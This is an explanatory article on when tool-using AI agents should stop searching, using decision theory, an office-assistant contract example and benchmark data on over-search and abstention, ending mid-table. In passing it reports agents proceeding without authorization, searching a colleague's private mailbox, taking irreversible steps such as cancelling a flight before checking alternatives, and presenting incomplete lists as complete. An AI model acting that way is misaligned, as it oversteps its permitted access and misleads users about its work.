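# Calibrating search effort so that tool-using AI agents know when to stop looking

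## What stopping means for an agent that searches with tools

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file browser, reads the result, and then decides whether to call another tool or stop. Stopping too early gives a wrong or incomplete answer. Searching too long wastes time and money, and it can take the agent into files and accounts it doesn't need for the task. Calibrating search effort means deciding how much to search based on what further searching would gain.

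For decades, economists have studied the same problem in shoppers comparing prices and employers interviewing candidates. The problem is more complicated for agents because they often search someone's files and accounts with tools that can change things as well as read them.

A manager might ask an office assistant of this kind when the company's contract with a supplier renews, because she has to give notice before that date if she wants to cancel. The assistant can look in the shared folder where the team keeps its current contracts, which is quick to search, or in an old archive of scanned paperwork, which is slow. It can also look in the mailbox of the colleague who negotiated the contract. His emails may well settle the date, but most of them have nothing to do with the supplier.

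### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of the available tools. The model outputs either a final response or a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool call.

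In the office assistant's case, the model reads the manager's question and searches the shared folder for the supplier's name. The search returns a few file names. The model opens the most promising one and finds an unsigned draft with a renewal date. It then has to choose again whether to give the manager that date, keep looking in the folder for a signed copy, or try the archive or the mailbox.

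Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* presents the loop in six lines of code. As long as the model's reply requests a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the messages and calls the model again. The loop exits when the model ends its turn or refuses, or when the reply reaches a length limit or a preset stop marker. A search usually ends because the model wrote a reply with no tool call in it, and the code doesn't check whether the search found what the user needed.

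The harness is the program that runs the tool calls and passes the results back to the model. It can also restrict which actions are available at a given step, so it can force a stop. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including every tool call, every result and the final answer. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. A flight-booking agent's trajectory may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The guide also notes that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. This matters for stopping because the same model may stop at different points under different harnesses.

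Researchers often make stopping an explicit finish action that submits the answer and ends the run. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents could search for a paragraph, look up the next sentence containing a keyword, or finish. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process formally. The agent's state consists of the question, its reasoning so far, the evidence and its past actions. From that state it picks an action, such as issuing a query, rewording one, calling a tool, or ending with a final answer. A reward then scores the result, and it can include deductions for the number of calls or the delay.

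A budget is a ceiling on a run. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for one agent tool, describes how a user can cap spending, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or working time. Runs have no ceiling by default. Other harnesses count turns. Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software describes a bug fix that takes three turns of tool calls and a fourth for the closing reply. With a cap of two turns, the run would have ended before the agent edited the file. A run that hits this cap returns an error and no final response, not even a partial answer. A budget can also be advisory. With Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model receives a running countdown of its tokens and can finish its work before they run out.

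Either way, a budget does not depend on what the agent has found, whereas a stopping rule uses the evidence so far to determine whether the agent should search again or finish. For example, the office assistant's rule might be to stop once a signed document gives the date. Finding the unsigned draft would not end the search under that rule, however much of the budget had been used.

### Four ways to stop

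The simplest way to stop is to answer. The assistant gives the manager a renewal date and preferably names the document it came from.

It can also abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the question has none or the evidence is too weak. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) sorts unanswerable questions into three kinds. Some are about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Some rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. The rest leave out essential information, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" refers to the country or the American state. Searching can't identify the winner of a tournament that hasn't happened, and a search about Georgia can return accurate results for the one the user didn't mean.

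*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for agents with tools. An abstention has to be an explicit refusal or a request for clarification at the end of the run. An agent has not abstained if it silently stops partway, or if it takes the risky step while voicing doubts. *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that agents have a "compliance bias" by default, a tendency to proceed without the inputs, evidence or authorization that a task needs. It attributes this bias to training on human feedback and to benchmarks that score agents on completing tasks.

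An agent that abstains after a failed search should also be clear about what the failure means. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". If the office assistant has looked only in the shared folder, it can report that the folder holds no signed contract, but not that no signed contract exists. A manager who took the first to mean the second might miss her notice period.

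Asking a person differs from abstaining, though Xie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both count a request for clarification as abstention. A question takes up somebody else's time, and the reply may let the agent complete the task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice between searching and asking with an example similar to the renewal date. An agent is handling a purchase and doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager would accept. The figure may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. Searching the records takes the agent's time and may fail. Asking interrupts the manager, who may be busy, and can hold up other agents waiting for her. Each failed search also makes the next one less promising, because it raises the chance that the figure was never in the records. In this model, the agent can keep searching while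 it waits for a reply and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In Codex, by contrast, a message containing a question ends the turn and hands control back to the user.

How readily agents ask questions seems to depend on the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic study, notes that on complex tasks the coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. But in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test in which agents operate a computer for simulated users, the tasks that left requirements unsaid were mostly requests for information, and only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of those tasks (GPT-6 Astra in 23.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%). Across all models and tasks, 53% of the questions concerned something the user had already stated,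 and 24% concerned something the user had left out.

The remaining choice is to leave one source for another. This is easy to overlook as a stopping decision because the run continues and only one line of search stops. Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain that the choice is hard because one useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, since a reworded query might work or the source might recover. An agent that leaves at the first useless result misses anything it would have found by trying again, but one that never leaves uses up its whole budget on a source that has failed. The office assistant faces this choice when its first search of the shared folder turns up only the draft. A second query with the supplier's former name might find the signed copy, or the copy may never have been there.

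### Good enough or complete

When to stop also depends on the task. Suppose the manager wants to know a supplier's opening hours. Once the agent has read them on the supplier's website, it can stop, because other pages would add very little. This is satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough.

Now suppose somebody has accidentally pasted a password into a file, and the manager wants to know every file that contains it. The agent can't stop at the first match, because other files may contain the password too. Missing one can be serious. GitHub, describing how it cleaned up its own code, explains that a credential left in a repository may be long out of date, or it "might still unlock production systems". This task calls for exhaustive search, so the agent should stop only when it has checked every file, or else say which ones it has not checked.

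*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) defines exhaustive search as a task in which the agent must return every document in a collection that matches a query. Precision is the share of returned documents that match, and recall is the share of matching documents that the agent returned. A search that stops too soon has low recall. In one task, the agent must find all of the around 400 clauses of a particular type in a collection of about 8,300 clauses from commercial contracts. The paper also reports that agents running on Codex rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even after reviewing less than half of a collection. For a user, that is worse than an incomplete list with a warning, because nothing prompts her to look further.

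Both kinds of task can involve the same folder and tools. "When does this contract renew?" has one answer, and a signed copy is enough to confirm it, but "Which of our contracts renew next year?" requires the agent to check all of them. Exhaustive search is even harder on the open web. In a folder the agent can at least count the files, but on the web nothing shows that the list is complete.

### The two costs of searching on

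Each further search adds to the cost of a run, which Xie and colleagues calculate as g + 0.25x + 500s, where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of search calls. They based the weights on typical commercial prices, so one search call costs as much as writing 500 tokens, and the text it returns adds to x. As Bolin explains, the harness sends the earlier results back to the model along with each new one, so the prompt keeps growing, and a long enough run can fill the model's context window, the most text it can handle at once. In the *MExAS* tests, Claude Opus 5.5 used 2.56 times as many tokens as the collections contained and still missed some of the documents.

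When nobody is watching, these costs can grow without anything going visibly wrong. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, a guide to spending caps for Anthropic's agents, that an "unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost" and that a research task "can drift into another hundred fetches".

Searching can also cause side effects, meaning changes, disclosures or access to sensitive data that the task did not require. Whether a step counts as a side effect depends on the authorization scope, which is the data, tools and actions that the user's request explicitly or implicitly permits. For example, a request for a renewal date plainly permits searching the shared folder and probably the archive. It is much less clear that it permits searching a colleague's mailbox, even if the assistant's login can open it.

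Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that only look something up, those that check a condition and those that change something. The danger is easiest to see with the last kind. Liu and colleagues describe agents that are told to cancel a flight and rebook a later one, cancel first, and only then discover that no suitable seat exists, which leaves the traveller without a flight. Searching mostly uses tools that only read, but reading can have side effects too. If the office assistant opens the mailbox, the colleague's private messages enter the prompt and the trajectory, and may end up in the reply.

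The token charges and the intrusion into the mailbox also affect different people. Whoever pays for the run can see the token charges on the bill, but the bill doesn't record the colleague's loss of privacy. A spending cap therefore gives him little protection, since a single look through his messages may be the cheapest search of the run.

### Over-search, under-search and calibration

An agent over-searches when it keeps searching even though further searches no longer improve the outcome enough to be worth doing. It under-searches when it finishes while another search would still have been worth doing. *HALT* (2026), which presents a method for stopping search agents, notes that even agents whose training rewards good searching make both errors. Measured rates of these errors vary considerably with the task and the model.

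Xie and colleagues define over-search more narrowly, as continuing to search after the model already has the correct answer. They concede that this point is hard to find in a single run, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons or waver between right and wrong answers as new results come in. So they look across many questions for the stage at which extra searches use more resources but produce hardly any more correct answers.

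Neither error is visible from the result alone. If the office assistant searches the archive and finds nothing, the search may still have been worth making, given what the assistant had seen beforehand. It might also reply with the date from the unsigned draft and be right, even though it skipped a quick search that any careful person would have made.

Correcting an agent that searches too little tends to make it search too much, and vice versa. Anthropic's tests for web search in its Claude app included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. The company warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic revised both the prompts and the tests many times to get the balance right.

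Calibration usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, it rains on about seven such days in ten. For stopping, calibration means that the effort an agent spends matches what further effort would gain. Zhang, Wan and colleagues show how to check an agent's probabilities. At each step, they asked the agent how likely it was to succeed if it kept searching and how likely if it answered now, using a copy of the conversation that the agent never saw again. They then compared the estimate for searching on with how the run ended, and the estimate for answering now with a replay in which the agent had to answer at that point. An agent can pass this check and still stop at the wrong time. For example, the office assistant might accurately judge that the archive is unlikely to hold the contract, but search it anyway.

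## When another search is worth its cost

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that people don't choose in the way economic theory assumed. To pick the best option, a person would have to value and rank every possible outcome and assign probabilities to them. Simon saw no evidence that anybody does this when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, look at their options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. Somebody selling a house, for example, might decide to accept the first offer of at least $15,000.

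Simon borrowed the psychological term "aspiration level" for the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options. With experience, the line rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which keeps a fruitless search from going on forever. In a second paper in 1956, he called this way of choosing "satisficing", and AI safety researchers later took it up as a possible limit on how hard a system pursues its goal.

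The office assistant's rule of stopping at a signed document is an aspiration level. It is easy to apply, but it doesn't specify when the assistant should lower its standard and report the date from the unsigned draft.

Simon worked out exactly what price the house seller should accept on a given day: the price the seller can expect on average by turning down that day's offers and choosing well from then on. But to calculate it, the seller needs to know how likely every possible offer is on every later day. Simon thought a real seller would start with a high price, watch the offers come in and adjust. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) made the same objection to the economist George Stigler, whose used-car buyer searches until the cost of looking further equals the expected return. Such a buyer has to estimate both quantities in a situation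 that is already too complicated. Simon did allow that an adaptive aspiration level might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included.

An AI agent can estimate the cost of another search more easily than a car buyer can, because the harness can record what each call costs. It is harder to estimate how much the search is likely to improve the answer.

### The value of information

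Decision analysts call that improvement the value of information. For a risk-neutral person, it is the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain fact before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that, when attitudes to risk matter, analysts also use the most a person should be willing to pay to learn the fact.

Under either definition, a search is worthless if no result could change the decision. If the manager will keep the supplier whatever the contract says, she won't be giving notice, so confirming the renewal date won't help her decide anything.

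Suppose she does want to cancel. Let a confirmed date be worth 1 to her and the draft's date 0.85, since the draft is probably right but might not match what the parties signed. If another look through the folder has a 0.6 chance of finding the signed copy, it adds 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 on average. That is more than its cost of 0.03, so the look is worth taking.

### Weitzman's rule

An agent with several sources must also decide what order to try them in and, after each one, whether to continue. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher he called Pandora. She faces several closed boxes, each with a reward inside and a fee for opening it. She knows how likely each possible reward is in each box, and the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. When she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found, or a fallback she had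 from the start.

Weitzman gave every box a number, its reservation value. Suppose Pandora already holds a reward z and can open just one particular box before she stops. If z is small, opening the box is worth the fee. If z is large, the box is unlikely to hold anything better. The reservation value is the z at which she would be equally happy either way. Leaving out delays, it solves

c = E[max(v − z, 0)]

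where c is the fee, v is the reward in the box and E is the average over everything the box might hold. The right-hand side is the expected improvement on z. It can't fall below zero, because Pandora keeps z if the box holds something worse.

Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward found so far is at least as high as the reservation value of every box still closed. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average. Each reservation value depends only on its own box, even though the reward in one box can affect whether the others are worth opening. An agent with ten sources can therefore calculate ten numbers instead of comparing more than three million possible search orders.

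The option worth most on its own isn't always the best one to try first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies, alpha and omega, and will use only one of them. Alpha saves the company 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker to develop, and on its own it is worth 55.5 against omega's 19.7. But the company should start with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3 on average, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, adds that trying the riskier option first can give the searcher more information about what to do next.

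For a search agent, this means it can be better to try a source with a small chance of settling the question before one that reliably returns something mediocre. How bad a source's poor results are doesn't affect its place in the order, because the agent can ignore them.

Search results often give only partial evidence, as the unsigned draft does. *Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2024) extends the model to boxes that reveal their value imperfectly. The same rule holds if Pandora replaces a box's true value with its expected value given what she saw inside.

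### The renewal date, worked through

Suppose each of the office assistant's sources has probability p of holding an answer worth 1 and otherwise holds nothing useful. Finding an answer then improves on z by 1 − z, so the equation becomes c = p(1 − z), which gives z = 1 − c/p.

| Source | Chance of a signed copy (p) | Cost (c) | Reservation value (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared folder | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
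| Colleague's mailbox | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Archive | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The assistant can fall back on the draft's date, worth 0.85. It searches the folder again because the folder's reservation value, 0.95, is higher. If it finds the signed copy, it stops. Otherwise it tries the mailbox, whose reservation value is 0.90. If that fails too, it reports the draft's date and mentions that the draft is unsigned. It never opens the archive, whose reservation value is below 0.85, because doing so would lower the expected value from 0.85 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.06 = 0.835.

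So far the mailbox's cost covers only tokens and time. Counting the intrusion on the colleague's privacy as a further cost of 0.20 raises the total to 0.25 and lowers the mailbox's reservation value to 0.50, so it stays closed. The manager loses very little, because the plan's average value falls only from 0.92 to 0.91 without the mailbox.

Weitzman mentions in a footnote that the model can also cover a source that might cause a catastrophic accident, ending the search and wiping out the reward. Suppose opening the mailbox had no privacy cost but a 5% chance of such an accident. With the draft in hand, opening it would be worth 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85) − 0.05, or about 0.83. That is less than the draft alone is worth, so the agent should leave the mailbox closed even though the chance of an accident is small.

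### Asking the same source again

In the Pandora's box problem, the searcher learns all she can from a box by opening it once. But one empty result is weak evidence that a database is broken, so an agent has to decide how many failures to accept before it gives up on that database.

Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a source works. If it works, each query has a 0.5 chance of returning something useful, regardless of earlier results. If it is broken, every query fails. A useful result would improve the answer by 0.7, and each query costs 0.05.

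Bayes' rule gives the chance that the source works after k failures in a row. A working source fails k times with probability 0.5^k, and a broken one always does, so the chance is

0.8 × 0.5^k / (0.8 × 0.5^k + 0.2)

Half of this is the chance that the next query succeeds, and multiplying by 0.7 gives the expected gain.

| Failures so far | Chance that the source works | Chance that the next query succeeds | Expected gain |
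|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

After four failed queries, the average gain from another query is 0.07, which is more than its cost of 0.05. After five, the average gain is less than the cost, and the agent should stop querying.

This calculation covers only the next query, which is enough in this example. Each failure lowers the chance that the source works, so the expected gain from another query can only fall while its cost stays the same. Once a single query isn't worth its cost, a longer series can't be either, because every later query would be worth even less. Until then, the agent does better by making the next query than by stopping.

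Here, the agent's average gain after costs depends heavily on when it stops. The gain is 0.23 if the agent gives up after one failure, about 0.41 if it gives up after five, and 0.28 if it keeps going until it succeeds or has used twenty queries. With a budget of fifty queries, it would lose slightly on average.

Looking only one step ahead can fail when an early query makes a later one more useful. For example, an agent looking for the date of a contract might first have to open an archive's index to learn how the archive names its files. The index doesn't contain the date, so opening it seems to gain nothing, but the next query might then find the contract immediately. The agent has to compare the effort of both steps with what they gain together.

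### Unknown values, linked sources and deadlines

The probabilities in these examples are invented, but a real agent has to estimate them. Simon raised this objection, and Adam (1999) answered part of it in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showing that simple reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn about the sources during the search.

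*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Weitzman's idea to language models without assuming that the probabilities are known. It compares this approach with best-of-N sampling, which generates a fixed number of responses to a prompt, uses a reward model to score them and keeps the best. Best-of-N puts the same effort into every prompt, even if the second response is already excellent.

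In their method, each new response is a box. One model fills all the boxes, so they are alike and a single threshold is enough. After a minimum number of responses, the program uses the better half of the scores to estimate how good further responses might be. It sets the threshold at the optimistic end of that estimate and stops when the best response so far exceeds it. Setting the threshold high protects against stopping too early when the first few responses happen to be poor. Scores aren't comparable across prompts, so the program converts each one into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response, judged against a response at the 99th percentile for the same prompt.

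Kalayci and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. To reach the same quality, the adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N, with the largest reduction at the strictest quality target. When both methods generated the same number of responses on average, the adaptive method won more than 54% of comparisons in most cost settings, where 50% would be a tie.

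These savings probably don't carry over directly to search, because an agent's sources differ from one another and often nothing scores what it finds. A model's responses to one prompt, by contrast, all come from the same distribution, and the reward model scores each one immediately.

Weitzman's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, and the office assistant's may not be. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that nobody ever saved a signed copy of the contract. If somebody did, the folder holds it with probability 0.8 and the mailbox with probability two-thirds. Before the search, the chances are 0.6 and 0.5, as before. But if the folder doesn't hold a signed copy, the chance that one exists anywhere drops from 0.75 to 0.375, and the mailbox's chance drops to 0.25. The mailbox's reservation value is now 0.80, below the draft's 0.85, so the assistant should stop. If it kept using the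 original figures, it would search the colleague's mail even though the expected benefit no longer justified doing so.

In this example the assistant can update its estimates after each search, but the general problem is much harder. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favor a box that reveals something about the others, but he saw no simple rule for how strongly to favor it. Sato and Shirakawa assume independence because they could not derive the optimal strategy without it.

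Weitzman's rule can fail badly when boxes have deadlines. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two boxes. In one version, each box costs about 0.99 to open and has a 1% chance of holding 100. Otherwise, box A holds 1 and box B holds nothing. Box B costs very slightly less to open, which gives it a reservation value of 1.01 against 1 for box A, so Weitzman's rule opens box B first. But Pandora can open box A only in the first round, so she loses the chance to open it. Her average net gain is about 0.01, while opening box A first would have brought her 1 on average.

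Qin and colleagues give a strategy that guarantees at least half of the best possible result. It picks a set of boxes that Pandora can open in time, fixes their order, and takes the first reward that passes a threshold. A cap on an agent's turns works like one deadline shared by every source. Qin and colleagues show that even with a shared deadline, no strategy that fixes its order in advance can guarantee more than about 78% of what a fully flexible one achieves. An agent with few turns left therefore has reason to reconsider the order of its remaining searches after every result. If the company in Weitzman's example had time for only one project, it should choose alpha.

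### How high to set the standard

An agent that can't calculate a reservation value may still need a standard for what is good enough. In *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2026) modeled a searcher with a limited number of periods. In each period she collects the reward of her current option. If the reward meets her threshold, she keeps that option for the remaining periods, and if not, she tries another. An agent choosing a database for the rest of a long job is in this position.

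Landgren and colleagues proved that the best threshold for accepting an option is above the average reward but finite. A searcher who accepts anything gets the average reward, and so does one who is never satisfied, because she keeps drawing new options until time runs out. More time raises the best threshold, and search costs lower it. It is also higher when successive options differ a lot, and when most options are somewhat better than average and a few are much worse.

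A searcher loses more by setting her threshold too high than by setting it too low by the same amount. With 100 periods and rewards that follow a bell curve, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, which takes about 18 tries to reach. If she insists on 3 standard deviations, she needs about 740 tries on average and has roughly an 87% chance of finding nothing acceptable in 100 periods. If she sets her threshold equally far below the best one, she settles within two or three tries for something that is still usually better than average.

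This is a reason to lean towards the lower threshold when the agent is unsure. Landgren and colleagues note an exception from earlier work by Kohn and Shavell. If the searcher is still learning what rewards are available, searching also provides information, which can justify a higher threshold. The model also fits less well when the agent needs a single answer, because the model's searcher has to give up one option to try the next, while an agent can return to a document it has already read.

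### When to search everything

A good find makes further search less valuable in Weitzman's model, because Pandora keeps only one reward, but not when every match counts. If the manager wants to find each file that contains a leaked password, the tenth match matters as much as the first. The agent should then decide on each file separately, and check it if the chance that it contains the password, multiplied by the harm of missing it, outweighs the burden of checking. If missing a copy would be 50,000 times as bad as checking one file, the agent should check every file with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing the password, which in practice may be all of them.

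Exhaustive search is also right when the user needs to know that something is absent, for example that none of the company's contracts renews in January. Looking only one step ahead is misleading here too, because the agent gains most of the value only when it has checked the last contract.

In both cases, the agent must be able to list the items in the collection, and the user's request must permit it to open every one. The harm of missing something must also outweigh the effort of checking everything.

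### Sources that are off limits

A side-effect penalty of 0.20 kept the office assistant out of the mailbox, but only because it already had a good draft. Without the draft, its fallback would be worth nothing. If it then found nothing in the folder or the archive, the mailbox's reservation value of 0.50 would exceed its fallback, and it would open the mailbox. So the penalty doesn't keep the assistant out when its other searches have failed and it has nothing else to offer.

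Higher stakes have the same effect. If the contract matters four times as much to the manager, a confirmed date is worth 4 and the draft's date 3.4. With the cost of opening the mailbox unchanged, its reservation value is 3.5, which exceeds 3.4, so the assistant will open it if the folder and the archive fail. A higher cost would only raise the stakes at which this happens. Whether the cost deters the assistant also depends on its own estimate of what the mailbox holds, so an assistant that is overconfident about finding the contract there is more likely to open it.

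If the manager has no right to authorize a search of her colleague's mail, the search's usefulness to her shouldn't affect the decision. The mailbox should come off the list of sources before the assistant calculates any reservation values, and the harness can enforce this by withholding access. Simon's 1955 paper suggests that when an option has several aspects a person can't measure on a common scale, it is satisfactory only if it meets a separate minimum on each. By that standard, a better chance of finding the date can't make up for reading private mail without permission.

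Assigning a search cost still works for sources the assistant may use, such as a paid database or the slow archive. A complete ban on the mailbox could keep the assistant from finding the only signed copy, but it can ask the colleague to look for it himself. Asking him is another source, with its own chance of success and cost. If he has a 0.8 chance of finding the contract and the interruption costs 0.08, asking him has a reservation value of 0.90. That is more than the draft is worth, so if the folder doesn't hold a signed copy, the assistant should ask him.

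## How much agents over-search and under-search

Weitzman's rule requires probabilities that researchers rarely know for a real agent, so they usually examine recorded runs. They check whether later searches improved the answer or whether the agent stopped before it had enough evidence.

### Questions with and without answers

Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA, a test of 1,188 questions. Half are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false or essential information is missing. The other half are answerable questions of similar length and subject. For example, a question about tigers' eggs is matched with one asking how many cubs a tiger has. A model scores by answering the answerable questions correctly and abstaining on the rest.

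The study tested nine models with and without a search tool: GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Hermes3-3B. The tool searched a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and each model could use it up to ten times per question. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates probably don't hold for current ones.

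With search, the average share of answerable questions answered correctly rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and the average rate of abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss. Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Search therefore helped most of these models a lot on answerable questions, with modest harm on unanswerable ones.

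Search may make abstaining harder because documents mostly record what people know, and few indicate that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that there was none. Six models abstained 89–99% of the time when they had retrieved only documents indicating there was no answer, but 16–20% of the time when they had retrieved only documents that seemed to support one. Only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

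### What a correct response costs

To measure over-search, Xie and colleagues introduced Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

TPC = total cost of all runs / number of correct responses

The cost of each run is g + 0.25x + 500s, as before, where g is the number of tokens written, x the number read and s the number of searches. A correct abstention counts as a correct response. Suppose a model writes 400 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice. The run costs 400 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,400. If every run costs that much and 60% of the responses are correct, the TPC is 2,400 / 0.6 = 4,000.

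A search that doesn't change the outcome raises the TPC because it adds tokens without adding a correct response. But a higher TPC doesn't prove that a model over-searched. Giving the nine models a search tool doubled their average TPC from 382 to 765, and the extra correct answers may well have been worth the added tokens. For a manager who could miss her notice period, a better answer is easily worth a few hundred more tokens.

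The evidence of over-searching is stronger when cost rises but accuracy doesn't. Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's limit on search turns in steps from 0 to 19. In the table, accuracy is the average of the model's scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Most search turns allowed | Accuracy (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70 | 6,510 |
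| 11 | 60.80 | 7,666 |
| 15 | 60.25 | 8,720 |
| 19 | 60.05 | 9,120 |

All of the model's accuracy gains came within the first three turns. Raising the limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled the TPC, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On answerable questions, o4-mini improved sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven. On unanswerable questions, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with a limit of 19. The trend is more informative than the absolute TPC values, since the same model had a TPC of only about 1,020 with up to ten searches in the main comparison.

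Xie and colleagues also measured surplus searches directly for six of the models. They took the questions a model had answered correctly and replayed each run with fewer of its search results to find the smallest number that still led to a correct answer. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%, or roughly one unnecessary search for every four questions. The researchers identified this excess in hindsight, whereas the models had to decide whether to search before seeing the results. The method can't detect under-search because it leaves out every question the model got wrong.

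### What makes over-search worse

More reasoning raised TPC but barely changed accuracy or abstention. When Xie and colleagues changed o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its TPC rose from 517 to 1,492, while answer accuracy went from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. The rise in TPC is clear, but the other two differences are small enough that they could easily be noise. The drop in abstention is about seven questions, and the model that graded the responses disagreed with a human annotator on 16 of a sample of 100. TPC was highest for o4-mini-deep-research, a version built for long research tasks, at 38,900, more than 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search.

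Searching also took more effort when sources were poor. Average TPC rose 3.6-fold when Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia's content removed. The models still answered 70.1% of answerable questions correctly, against 71.4% with Wikipedia, so some of the extra effort may have been worthwhile. Live web search gave the best answer accuracy, 72.3%, but the lowest abstention rate, 46.5%.

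Earlier questions in a conversation can affect whether a model abstains later. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that always ended with the same test question. After a series of answerable questions, the model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate stayed stable or improved slightly. They call this a snowball effect because the model carries a pattern of answering or abstaining into the next turn. TPC rose with conversation length in every case, though some of that increase is unavoidable because the model has to reread the earlier turns.

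Xie and colleagues got six models to abstain more often by telling them that abstaining was acceptable, showing them examples of it, or having them judge whether a question was answerable before replying. These changes raised the average abstention rate from 50.2% to between 60.2% and 63.4%, and lowered answer accuracy by less than two points. All three also lowered the average TPC, and telling the models they could abstain lowered it most, from 733 to 555. Adding ten artificial documents per question, each saying the question had no answer, raised abstention only to 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low for the models to see. Even with the best of these fixes, the models tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

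### Newer agents and longer searches

The models in OverSearchQA typically made less than one search per question, so we can learn little from it about agents that search dozens of times. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that require evidence from several documents. Each agent had the same search tool and up to 128 turns. Human annotators had already marked which documents in the benchmark's collection of about 100,000 help with each question, so the researchers could check whether each search found anything new.

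| Agent | Correct answers (%) | Median searches | Runs with no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 33 | 12.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 30 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Deepseek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 21 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 22 | 16.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 14 | 9.8 |

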